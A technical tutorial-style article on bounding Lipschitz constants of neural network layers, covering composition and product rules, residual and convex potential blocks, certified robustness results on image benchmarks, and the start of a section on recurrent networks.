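# Lipschitz bounds for residual, recurrent, pooling, normalization and attention layers

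## Lipschitz constants and the rules for combining them

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can increase the distance between two inputs. For example, the constant is 5 if the function makes some pair of inputs five times as far apart and increases no other pair's distance by a larger factor. Rudolf Lipschitz stated a version of the condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, and about a decade later used it to show when a differential equation has only one solution (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). In deep learning, the function is a neural network or one of its layers, and the constant limits how far a small change to an image or a text can shift the output. Researchers use such limits to prove that a classifier withstands tampering, to stabilise the training of generative models, and to build invertible networks.

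No practical method computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a large trained network from its weights. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). So people bound each layer separately and combine the bounds using a few short rules. Each rule has a condition or weakness that matters when networks contain gates, skip connections or attention.

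### Norms, domains and margins

A function f has Lipschitz constant L, also written Lip(f), if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures a vector's length. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The maximum norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. A function usually has a different Lipschitz constant in each norm, and all the bounds in a chain must use the same one. For vectors with n coordinates, ‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √n ‖x‖∞, so converting a bound partway through the chain can increase it by a factor of √n.

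A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds on a stated bounded set or at one point. Tutorial notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2019) illustrate the difference with x². Its slope never exceeds 2b on the interval from 0 to b, so 2b is a local constant there, but the slope grows without limit on the whole half-line, so no global constant exists. Some functions have no Lipschitz constant even on a bounded set. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of √|x|, which becomes arbitrarily steep near 0 and therefore has no constant on any interval around 0. A continuously differentiable function, however, has a Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set.

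The Lipschitz constant L of a classifier's scores gives a radius around each input within which the prediction cannot change. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score; its margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed that no perturbation of Euclidean length below margin/(√2·L) can change the prediction. With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the radius is 3/(1.414 × 2), or about 1.06. The √2 appears because the gap between two scores is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has entries +1 and −1 for those two classes and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. In the maximum norm, one score can fall by L times the size of the perturbation while another rises by as much, so the divisor becomes 2L and the radius 0.75. Brau and colleagues give the formula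 for every p-norm and caution that the guarantee does not make the prediction correct, since a classifier that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout the radius.

The tightness of these bounds matters in practice because the radius is inversely proportional to L. A bound ten times too large gives a radius ten times too small.

### The Jacobian theorem

For a differentiable function the constant is a question about derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A theorem that Kim and colleagues take from Federer's 1969 textbook gives

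Lip(f) = sup over x of ‖J(x)‖.

The Lipschitz constant is at least ‖J(x)‖ at every x, because a very short step from x in the worst direction is stretched by almost exactly that factor. It is also at most the supremum of ‖J‖ over all inputs. The change in the output from y to x is the integral of the Jacobian along the straight line between them, so its norm is at most that supremum times the distance from y to x.

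*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex domains because the straight line has to lie inside the domain. A function that equals 0 on [0, 1] and 10 on [2, 3], and is undefined in between, has a derivative of zero throughout its domain but a Lipschitz constant of 10. Kinks are less of a problem. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, and Scaman and Virmaux take the supremum over the remaining points.

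A linear layer Wx + b has the Jacobian W at every point, so its Lipschitz constant is the norm of W. This is the largest singular value, or spectral norm, when distances are measured in the Euclidean norm, and the largest row sum of absolute entries when they are measured in the maximum norm. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), these are √2 and 2. Software usually finds the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so it can't be relied on as an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore derived an error term that, when added to the estimate, gives an upper bound with a stated probability.

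The Lipschitz constant of an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately is its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Softmax, which turns a vector of scores into positive weights summing to 1, mixes coordinates, and its constant in the Euclidean norm is 1/2. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave 1 for both the sigmoid and softmax, which is a valid bound but larger than necessary.

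### Composition, sums, tokens and stacks

**Composition multiplies.** Apply the definition to g, then to f:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − y‖.

Applying this rule repeatedly to a plain network of linear maps and ReLUs bounds its Lipschitz constant by the product of the linear maps' spectral norms. The rule also works locally, but to bound g ∘ f on a set S, the constant of g has to hold on f(S), which requires bounding the intermediate values first.

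For sums, the triangle inequality gives Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g). Equality holds when f = g. The bound is loosest when g = −f, because f + g is then constant and has Lipschitz constant 0, while the bound is 2 Lip(f).

**Applying one map to each token separately keeps its constant.** A transformer receives a sequence of vectors, its tokens, and many of its layers process each token with the same function f. Measure the distance between two sequences by summing squares over all tokens. Then

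Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)‖₂² ≤ Lip(f)² Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖₂²,

and taking roots gives Lip(f), however long the sequence. Nothing smaller will do, since two sequences may differ in a single token. The maximum norm gives the same answer.

**Stacking outputs gives a constant of at most the root of the sum of squares in the Euclidean norm.** If f and g take the same input and the network stacks their outputs, the squared change in the stack is the sum of the two squared changes, so its constant is at most √(Lip(f)² + Lip(g)²). In the maximum norm only the larger change counts, and the constant is exactly the larger of the two. The Euclidean bound is exact when f and g both return x, because stacking two copies of x multiplies every distance by √2. But if f returns the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and g the second, the stack equals the input, so its constant is 1, while the bound is √2.

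Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that if a layer consists of pieces with Lipschitz constant at most L, each using some subset of the input, then the layer has a Euclidean constant of at most √n·L, where n is the largest number of pieces that use any one coordinate. For example, n is 1 when each piece acts on a separate token and 2 when two functions share the same input. The theorem also applies to pooling and convolution, where the windows overlap.

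### Multiplying two functions of the input

Gates in recurrent networks multiply the state by a number that itself depends on the state. Attention multiplies a matrix of weights by the tokens from which it computed those weights. Neither is a composition or a sum, and the rule they need has an extra condition. Write Δf and Δg for the changes in f and g when the input moves from y to x. Adding and subtracting the mixed term f(x)g(y) splits the change in the product into two parts:

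Δ(fg) = f(x)·Δg + g(y)·Δf.

Taking norms gives

Lip(fg) ≤ sup|f| · Lip(g) + sup|g| · Lip(f).

The product rule requires both functions to be bounded because it uses their suprema. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x both have constant 1, but their product, x², has no global Lipschitz constant. On the interval from 0 to b, the rule gives b + b = 2b, which is the exact constant. Course notes from UC Riverside obtain the two suprema from compactness, since a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum.

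The same proof works for matrices. *Adaptive Group Lasso Neural Network Models for Functions of Few Variables* (2021) states the result for bounded matrix-valued functions and extends it to a product of N factors. The bound has one term per factor, equal to that factor's Lipschitz constant times the suprema of all the others. An ordinary linear layer Wx is also a product, but W does not vary with the input, so its term vanishes and the bound reduces to ‖W‖.

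*Neural Flows* (2021) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a product in a variant of the gated recurrent unit. One of the unit's gates is r(h) = β·σ(f_r(h)), where h is the state, σ the sigmoid, β a positive scale and f_r a contraction, meaning a map with constant below 1. The gate never exceeds β, and its constant is below β/4 because the sigmoid's constant is 1/4. The coordinates of h stay between −1 and 1, so the entry-by-entry product of gate and state has a constant below β·1 + 1·β/4 = 5β/4. Without the limit on h, the second term would be unbounded.

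An infinite bound from the product rule doesn't rule out a finite Lipschitz constant, because bounded factors are sufficient for a finite constant but not necessary. For example, the activation function Swish is x·σ(x). Its first factor is unbounded, so the rule gives infinity, yet Luo and colleagues put its constant at about 1.1, because the sigmoid flattens out as x grows. Showing that dot-product attention has no global constant therefore takes a separate argument. The rule can also be loose when its bound is finite. For sin x · cos x it gives 2, but the product equals ½ sin 2x and has constant 1.

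### Networks with more than one path

Most current architectures have branches that later rejoin, and the rules so far are enough to handle them. In the diagram below, each number is the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, and ReLU has constant 1.

```
              ┌── ReLU ── B (3) ──┐
x ── A (2) ───┤                   + ── D (1.5) ── output
              └───── C (0.5) ─────┘
```

We can calculate the constant from left to right. The output of A has constant 2 with respect to x. The upper arm multiplies this by 1 and by 3, giving 6, and the lower arm multiplies it by 0.5, giving 1. Adding the arms gives 7, and D multiplies this by 1.5, giving 10.5. We can also multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add the results. The upper path gives 2 × 1 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 and the lower gives 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, which again add up to 10.5. A skip connection is an arm with constant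 1, so a residual block has the factor 1 + branch constant.

Scaman and Virmaux automated the left-to-right version in an algorithm called AutoLip. For each operation in the computation graph, it multiplies the largest possible norm of the derivative with respect to each input by the bound already found for that input, then sums the products. The result is sometimes exact. In their example, ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, the first term contributes 1/2 and the second 1/2 + ω, and the total of 1 + ω is the true constant.

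Luo and colleagues state the sum over paths as a theorem and believe it to be new in that form, although expanding the AutoLip recursion gives the same expression. They also treat networks that narrow to a single node between blocks, as the diagram does before and after its two arms. For these networks, one can bound each block and multiply the bounds, which gives 2 × (3 + 0.5) × 1.5 = 10.5 for the diagram. If each block's bound is a sum over its paths, multiplying out the brackets gives exactly the sum over all paths, so Luo and colleagues seem wrong to call the factored form significantly tighter. It does take less computation. Fifty blocks with two arms each contain 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵, but the factored form needs only fifty small sums. It becomes tighter when a sharper bound for a particular block replaces that block's sum.

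### Why the product comes out too large

Suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, and the second layer does the reverse:

M₁ = diag(3, 1), M₂ = diag(1, 3), M₂M₁ = diag(3, 3).

Each layer has a constant of exactly 3, so the composition rule gives a bound of 9. However, the two layers together multiply every vector by 3, so the composition's best constant is 3. The bound is loose because M₂ does not stretch the direction that M₁ stretches most. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity (2018)* notes more generally that a product of best constants need not be the best constant of the composition.

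Scaman and Virmaux found that, with activations between the layers, the product is exact only if each activation maps the output direction of one layer's largest stretch onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. A ReLU can only keep or erase coordinates, so it can do little to align the two directions. For an idealised wide network, with random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, they calculated that each activation lowers the achievable bound by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activations between them, which lower the bound by a factor of roughly 100.

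They also trained small networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search over the input plane comes close to the true constant. Their SeqLip method, shown in the table, refines the product by searching for the activation pattern that best aligns each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
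| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From four layers to ten, the product grows almost 600-fold while the constant found by grid search grows only 2.6-fold, so the product goes from 5 times too large to over 1,100 times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million. On an ordinarily trained image network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere, which was itself only 1.13 times the local figures. Their search may have missed steeper gradients, so the bound is at most about 40 times too large. Most of the slack in that network still seems to come from the multiplication rather than from requiring a constant that holds everywhere.

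These measurements date from 2018, and Brau and colleagues still describe the product as overly pessimistic for networks trained without regard to it. Since then, the common remedy has been to change the network so that every layer has a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 too. Square orthogonal matrices work especially well for this because they preserve the length of every vector. They stretch no direction more than another, so misalignment between layers cannot loosen the bound, and a chain of them has a constant of exactly 1. Any remaining slack in the bound comes from the activations between the matrices.

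## Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x). The skip connection carries x past the branch g, which usually consists of two or three linear or convolutional layers with activations between them. The design became standard with the ResNet image classifiers of 2015, because very deep networks train more easily when each block only has to learn a correction to its input. Transformers have the same structure around each attention layer. By the sum rule, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). This bound holds for every branch, but it is often far larger than the true constant, and these overestimates multiply across the blocks of a deep network. Researchers have therefore looked for branches that allow a smaller bound.

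### Bounds from above and below

Write F(x) = x + g(x) and L = Lip(g). For any two inputs x and y,

F(x) − F(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second bracket has length at most L‖x − y‖. Adding it to x − y can lengthen that vector by at most L‖x − y‖ and shorten it by at most the same amount, so

(1 − L) ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖x − y‖.

The argument holds in any norm. If L = 0.3, the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. If L is 1 or more, the lower bound is zero or negative and therefore trivial.

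When the branch is a contraction, so that L is below 1, the block is invertible: every vector is the output of exactly one input. The lower bound proves half of this, since two different inputs stay a positive distance apart and so can't share an output. For the other half, we need an x with x + g(x) = y for any given y. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, rewrite the equation as x = y − g(x) and solve it by repetition. Start with x⁰ = y and compute

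xⁱ⁺¹ = y − g(xⁱ).

Each step multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most L. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the sequence therefore converges to the equation's unique solution from any starting point. After n steps, the remaining error is at most Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the length of the first step. For L = 0.5, ten steps reduce this bound to about 0.002 of that length, while for L = 0.9 the same reduction takes about 80 steps. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps, depending on L, were usually enough in its experiments on reconstructing signals from indirect measurements.

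The lower bound also implies that the inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (2023) states more specifically that the inverse is 1/(1 − L²) times a residual block whose branch also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Applying the upper bound to this block gives the same bound for the inverse, (1 + L)/(1 − L²) = 1/(1 − L).

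A contractive branch is sufficient but not necessary for invertibility. For example, the branch g(x) = 2x has Lipschitz constant 2, but its block x + g(x) = 3x is invertible. The condition can't be weakened to L ≤ 1, because g(x) = −x has constant 1 and its block sends every input to zero.

To keep L below 1, Behrmann and colleagues built the branch from activations with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 and convolutions rescaled during training to spectral norms below 1. They estimated the norms by power iteration, which underestimates them, so they computed the exact norms after training to confirm that the condition held. Their invertible classifiers performed about as well as ordinary ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Invertibility also lets the network be used as a generative model. Running it forwards on an image and tracking how it changes volume gives the image's probability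 density, and running it backwards on random noise produces new images. Kim and colleagues later built invertible attention in the same way.

### Fifty blocks in a row

In a stack of n blocks whose branches all have constant L, the composition rule gives an upper bound of (1 + L)ⁿ. If L is below 1, the lower bounds multiply too, giving (1 − L)ⁿ, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) uses this pair for stacked residual layers. For fifty blocks the numbers are:

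| Branch constant | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 0.005 |
| 1/50 | 2.69 | 0.36 |

With a branch constant of 1, the upper bound is 2⁵⁰, because each of the 2⁵⁰ paths through the network contributes 1. With a branch constant of 1/n, the bound is (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is below e ≈ 2.718 for every n. So a network can be arbitrarily deep and keep a small bound if its branch constants are inversely proportional to its depth.

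A classifier with a margin of 3 has a certified radius of 0.79 if the bound is 2.69, but only 0.018 if it is 117. But the lower bound of 0.36 means that fifty blocks with branch constant 1/50 can't bring any two images closer together than about a third of their original distance. A classifier needs to ignore most of the differences between images of the same class, so the layers after the stack have to discard them.

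### When the bound is exact and when it is far off

The upper bound is exact when g(x) = cx with c positive, because the block is then (1 + c)x and has Lipschitz constant 1 + c. A stack of n such blocks has constant (1 + c)ⁿ, so no tighter bound is possible from the branch constants alone.

For g(x) = −0.5x, the branch has Lipschitz constant 0.5, so the bound for the block is 1.5. The block computes x + g(x) = 0.5x, so its true constant is 0.5. For fifty such blocks in sequence, the bound is about 6 × 10⁸, while the true constant is about 10⁻¹⁵.

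The reason is that the triangle inequality uses only the lengths of the two vectors and ignores the angle between them. In the Euclidean norm, write Δx for the change in the input and Δg for the change in the branch's output. Then

‖Δx + Δg‖² = ‖Δx‖² + 2⟨Δx, Δg⟩ + ‖Δg‖².

The inner product in the middle is largest when the two changes point the same way, and the block can reach 1 + L only in that case. When they point in opposite directions, the branch cancels part of the skip path. When they are always at right angles, the constant is at most √(1 + L²). For example, a branch that rotates the plane by 90 degrees has L = 1, and its block has constant √2 instead of 2.

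Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that the bound is unlikely to be tight in practice, because two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, because trained weights are not random, and a single direction in which the branch reinforces the skip path is enough to bring the constant near 1 + L. Guaranteeing a tighter bound requires some known structure in the branch.

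### Weighted skip connections

The simplest change is to take a weighted average of the two paths:

F(x) = (1 − a)x + a·g(x), with a between 0 and 1.

The sum rule now gives the bound (1 − a) + a·Lip(g). If the branch has constant at most 1, the block's bound is at most 1, and so is the bound for any number of stacked blocks. A branch with constant 2 and a = 0.1 gives a block bound of 1.1.

The bound still ignores cancellation. With g(x) = −x and a = 0.5, the output is always zero, but the bound is 1. However, the bound no longer grows with depth, because the block is equivalent to an ordinary residual block with branch (a/(1 − a))·g whose output is multiplied by 1 − a, which offsets the possible growth.

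The reduction also applies to the skip path. After fifty blocks with a = 0.5, the skip-only path multiplies x by about 10⁻¹⁵, so the skip connections largely fail to preserve the input. With a = 1/50, it multiplies x by 0.36, but each branch's output is scaled by 1/50. A smaller a therefore preserves more of the input but weakens the branches. Researchers have since trained whole transformers with skips of this kind.

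### Linear branches

If the branch is a matrix W with no activation, the block is x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly the norm of I + W, which software can estimate directly. The constant is 0.5 for W = −0.5·I and √2 for the 90-degree rotation.

Hu and colleagues built their Linear ResNet, or LiResNet, from such blocks. Each branch is a single convolution. Adding 1 to the kernel's central weight from each channel to itself combines the skip connection and the branch into one equivalent convolution, and power iteration then estimates its norm. The activation comes after the addition, outside the block, and they used one that sorts the coordinates in pairs and has Lipschitz constant 1. Combining the skip connection and the branch removes the slack inside each block, but the bound for the network is still a product over its layers, so it can be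 loose when successive layers stretch different directions.

An ordinary convolution can represent the same map as a residual block with a single convolution, but the two train differently. The residual block's weights start near zero, so the block starts near the identity and gradients pass through many blocks without fading.

Their experiments also show how a loose bound can damage a network. The training method, GloRo, raises every rival class's score by the largest gain that the Lipschitz bound allows from a perturbation of the chosen size. The network must still classify correctly with these raised scores, so training shrinks any weights that raise the bound, even if they don't raise the true Lipschitz constant. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three designs with the same width and loss function. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies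 correctly and whose predicted class provably doesn't change under any perturbation within a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The ordinary residual networks trained at every depth, but their certified accuracy stayed five to six points below the linear ones. This gap would be expected if the factor 1 + Lip(g) forces training to weaken the branches too much. Depth helped modestly, adding about one point between 6 and 18 blocks.

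The largest LiResNets reached certified accuracies of 70.1% on CIFAR-10, 41.5% on CIFAR-100 and 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These were records for deterministic certificates in 2023. The networks were trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model; without them, the accuracies were 66.9%, 38.3% and 30.6%. On the full ImageNet dataset the network reached 35.0%, which Hu and colleagues believe was the first deterministic certificate at that scale. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the image, had already achieved higher figures on ImageNet. However, its guarantee can fail with a small probability, and limiting that probability to 0.1% takes about 100,000 extra passes per image. The Lipschitz method certified all 50,000 validation images in under a minute. The same group also tried attention layers with this method,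 but the results were weaker.

### Splitting the activation into a linear part and a remainder

Most branches contain an activation, so the norm of I + W is not available. But part of an activation behaves like a linear map, and that part can be combined with the skip connection before taking norms. For ReLU the split is

relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first half is linear, and the second has slopes of −1/2 and +1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 instead of 1.

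Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, apply this to blocks of the form

h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx),

where H, G and W are matrices and φ is an activation whose slopes all lie between α and β, with 0 ≤ α ≤ β. An ordinary skip connection has H = I. The sum and composition rules give the naive bound

‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖.

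Now write φ(z) = ½(α + β)z + ψ(z). Subtracting the average slope leaves a remainder ψ with slopes between −½(β − α) and +½(β − α). Substituting this into the block gives

h(x) = (H + ½(α + β)GW)x + Gψ(Wx),

and the triangle inequality then yields

Lip(h) ≤ ‖H + ½(α + β)GW‖ + ½(β − α)‖G‖‖W‖.

This bound is never larger than the naive bound. By the triangle inequality and ‖GW‖ ≤ ‖G‖‖W‖, the first norm is at most ‖H‖ + ½(α + β)‖G‖‖W‖, and adding the second term gives ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖. If the activation is linear, then α = β, so the second term is zero and the bound is the exact norm that LiResNet uses.

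The scalar block x − relu(x) has H = 1, G = −1, W = 1, α = 0 and β = 1. The naive bound is 1 + 1 = 2, and the refined bound is |1 − ½| + ½ = 1. The function equals x for negative x and 0 for positive x, so its steepest slope is 1 and the refined bound is exact. For x + relu(x), the refined bound is |1 + ½| + ½ = 2, which is also exact. The naive bound is the same for both blocks because it does not depend on the sign of G.

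In one dimension the refined bound is exact whenever the activation attains its extreme slopes. In higher dimensions it can be loose, because its two terms may be largest in different directions. Consider a block on two coordinates that leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ by x₁ − 2relu(x₁) = −|x₁|. No distance increases, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Here H = I, W = diag(1, 0) and G = −2W, so the naive bound is 1 + 2 = 3. The refined bound is 2. Its first term is the norm of H + ½GW = diag(0, 1), which is 1 and comes entirely from x₂. The remainder adds ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which comes entirely from x₁.

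Fazlyab and colleagues also extend the method across layers. After splitting every activation, they multiply out the linear parts of successive layers and take the norms of the resulting matrices. This accounts for misalignment between layers, which a product of separate norms can't do. A network with L layers needs on the order of L² norm calculations instead of L, although a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel.

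They tested the bound on convolutional networks without skip connections. Averaged over pairs of classes, the refined bound lowered an estimate based on the whole network's constant from 2,760 to 420 for MNIST, from 140 to 23 for CIFAR-10 and from 2,057 to 60 for Tiny-ImageNet. These comparisons favour the refined bound somewhat, because training had kept that bound small and had not targeted the naive one. They are still the right comparisons for certification, because a bound is useful if a network can be trained to satisfy it. On the MNIST network, the naive bound certified barely 1% of the test digits at a radius of 1.58, while certified accuracy with the refined bound was 63%.

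### Convex potential layers

The two-coordinate example had a constant of 1, but neither formula could prove it. There is a whole family of such blocks, and a proof that looks at the Jacobian as one matrix covers all of them. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, define the convex potential layer as

F(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

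where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, ‖W‖ its spectral norm, b a vector of constants and σ an activation whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. The example above has W = diag(1, 0) and b = 0.

The layer's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and the proof takes four steps.

1. At a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes, which all lie between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is J = I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW.
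2. For any vector v, the number vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared coordinates of Wv, each weighted by a slope. It is therefore at least 0 and at most ‖Wv‖², which is at most ‖W‖²‖v‖². Since WᵀDW is symmetric, its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖².
3. Multiplying by 2/‖W‖² puts the eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting from the identity puts the eigenvalues of J between −1 and 1.
4. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. So ‖J‖ ≤ 1 at every input where the derivative exists, and the Jacobian theorem gives Lip(F) ≤ 1.

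The transpose is essential because replacing Wᵀ with an unrelated matrix would generally make the Jacobian asymmetric, and its eigenvalues would then no longer bound its norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues but a norm of 10. For comparison, applying the refined bound of Fazlyab and colleagues to a convex potential layer with ReLU gives 2 − s²/‖W‖², where s is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. This equals 1 only if W stretches every vector by the same factor.

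The name refers to a convex function, called the potential, whose gradient is the branch, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on the potential. Such a step never moves two points farther apart if it is short enough. Meunier and colleagues prove that the limit on the step size is 2 divided by the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. For example, the scalar layer x − c·relu(x) has slopes 1 and 1 − c, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for c up to 2 and c − 1 after that.

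Because the layer uses the longest permitted step, any underestimate of the norm raises its Lipschitz bound above 1. If power iteration returns a value 1% too low, the step is 2% too long and the layer's bound rises to 1.04. The largest network in the study had 135 such layers, and if all of them had this error, their combined bound would be about 200. Meunier and colleagues ran one iteration per training step but 100 before certifying, which they found sufficient for convergence.

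On CIFAR-10, that network certified 64.4% of test images at radius 36/255, against 62.7% for the best comparable network with orthogonal matrices that Meunier and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-100, the orthogonal network was ahead, 34.4% to 33.4%. Meunier and colleagues suggest that their certificates may understate the true robustness, because the layer can shrink distances while an orthogonal matrix preserves them. With W = diag(1, 0.7), for example, the second coordinate has slope 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02 wherever its ReLU is active, so the layer shrinks differences in that coordinate by a factor of 50. A stack of such layers may have a true Lipschitz constant well below the bound of 1 used in the certificate. In the later comparison by Hu and colleagues, a LiResNet with 5 million parameters matched the 64.4% of the convex potential network, which had 236 million, although part of the reduction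 in size came from a better loss function.

### What the restrictions cost

Networks with small Lipschitz bounds lose some ordinary accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues trained the same eight-layer convolutional design on CIFAR-10 with and without the refined bound in the loss. Without it, the network classified 87.5% of test images correctly, but none could be certified at radius 36/255. With it, the network classified 74.8% correctly, and 64.2% could be certified. The residual designs do better but still lose accuracy. The convex potential network classified 78.5% correctly, and the best LiResNet classified 82.1%.

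Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that networks of convex potential layers with ReLU can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on any closed and bounded set. The approximation can be as close as desired, given enough width and depth. For single-output functions, this rules out one possible explanation, that networks built from layers with constant 1 can't approximate some functions with constant 1.

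The construction depends on the fact that one of these layers can sort two numbers. Take W = (−1, 1)/√2, which has norm 1, and b = 0. Then

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − relu(x₂ − x₁)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)).

For example, the input (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). By repeating this sorting, a network can compute the maximum or minimum of any list of numbers. Every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so a network can represent it exactly. Functions made of flat pieces, with Lipschitz constant at most 1, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

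The theorem lets the first linear map, which raises the input to the network's width, have any norm, provided that the whole network has Lipschitz constant at most 1. In practice, people limit this map's norm to 1 so that the product of the layers' constants guarantees the bound, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with this limit. Murari and colleagues therefore designed a second architecture in which every constraint is explicit and easy to enforce. It places linear maps between the blocks and needs only d + 3 coordinates per layer for an input with d coordinates. Two coordinates hold the numbers to compare, a third keeps a running maximum, and the other d store a copy of the input so that the network can compute each new linear piece as needed.

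In this second architecture, the first map can stretch Euclidean distances by a factor of √3 because it copies information from the input into several places. The network as a whole still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because the constraints limit each part of the vector separately and the output is a weighted combination whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms would not give this bound.

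The theorems establish that suitable weights exist. They don't bound the number of layers needed for a given accuracy or show that training will find the weights, so the architecture may still cause the lost accuracy at practical sizes. For networks with several outputs, such as most classifiers, the result is weaker because the approximating network may have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

A poor method of enforcing the bound can restrict the network far more than the bound requires. In a convex potential layer, the branch has one hidden layer, and checking the constraint only requires computing a spectral norm. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, tried to allow branches with several hidden layers. They combined the conditions on all the weights into one large symmetric matrix. The block satisfies the desired Lipschitz bound if this matrix has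 no positive eigenvalue. No convenient formula gives the eigenvalues, so they used the Gershgorin circle theorem. It states that each eigenvalue differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If every diagonal entry is negative and at least as large in absolute value as the sum for its row, no eigenvalue can be positive.

This test never accepts a matrix that violates the condition, but it can reject matrices that satisfy it. The matrix with rows (−4, 2) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues −5 and 0, so it satisfies the condition, but it fails the test because the off-diagonal entry in the second row is larger in absolute value than the diagonal entry. In a deep branch, this excess strictness accumulates from layer to layer. Juston and colleagues found that the accumulated factors forced the branch's first weight matrix almost to zero,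 which effectively removed the nonlinear part and left the block as a linear map.

The network produced a straight line when trained on ½ sin x between −2π and 2π, with every optimizer, activation, size and learning rate tried. The function's Lipschitz constant is ½, well within the permitted bound of 1, and by the density theorem, networks of convex potential layers can approximate it as closely as desired. The failure therefore came from the crude eigenvalue estimate rather than the Lipschitz bound.

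## Recurrent networks unrolled through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one vector at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every step:

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t).

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state, W and U are matrices, and φ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh or ReLU. Unrolling the network over T steps turns it into an equivalent plain network with T layers, which share the same W and U and each receive a new input. The composition rule applies to the unrolled network, but because inputs enter at every layer, the bound depends on which inputs change and which states we measure.

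### What changes and what is measured

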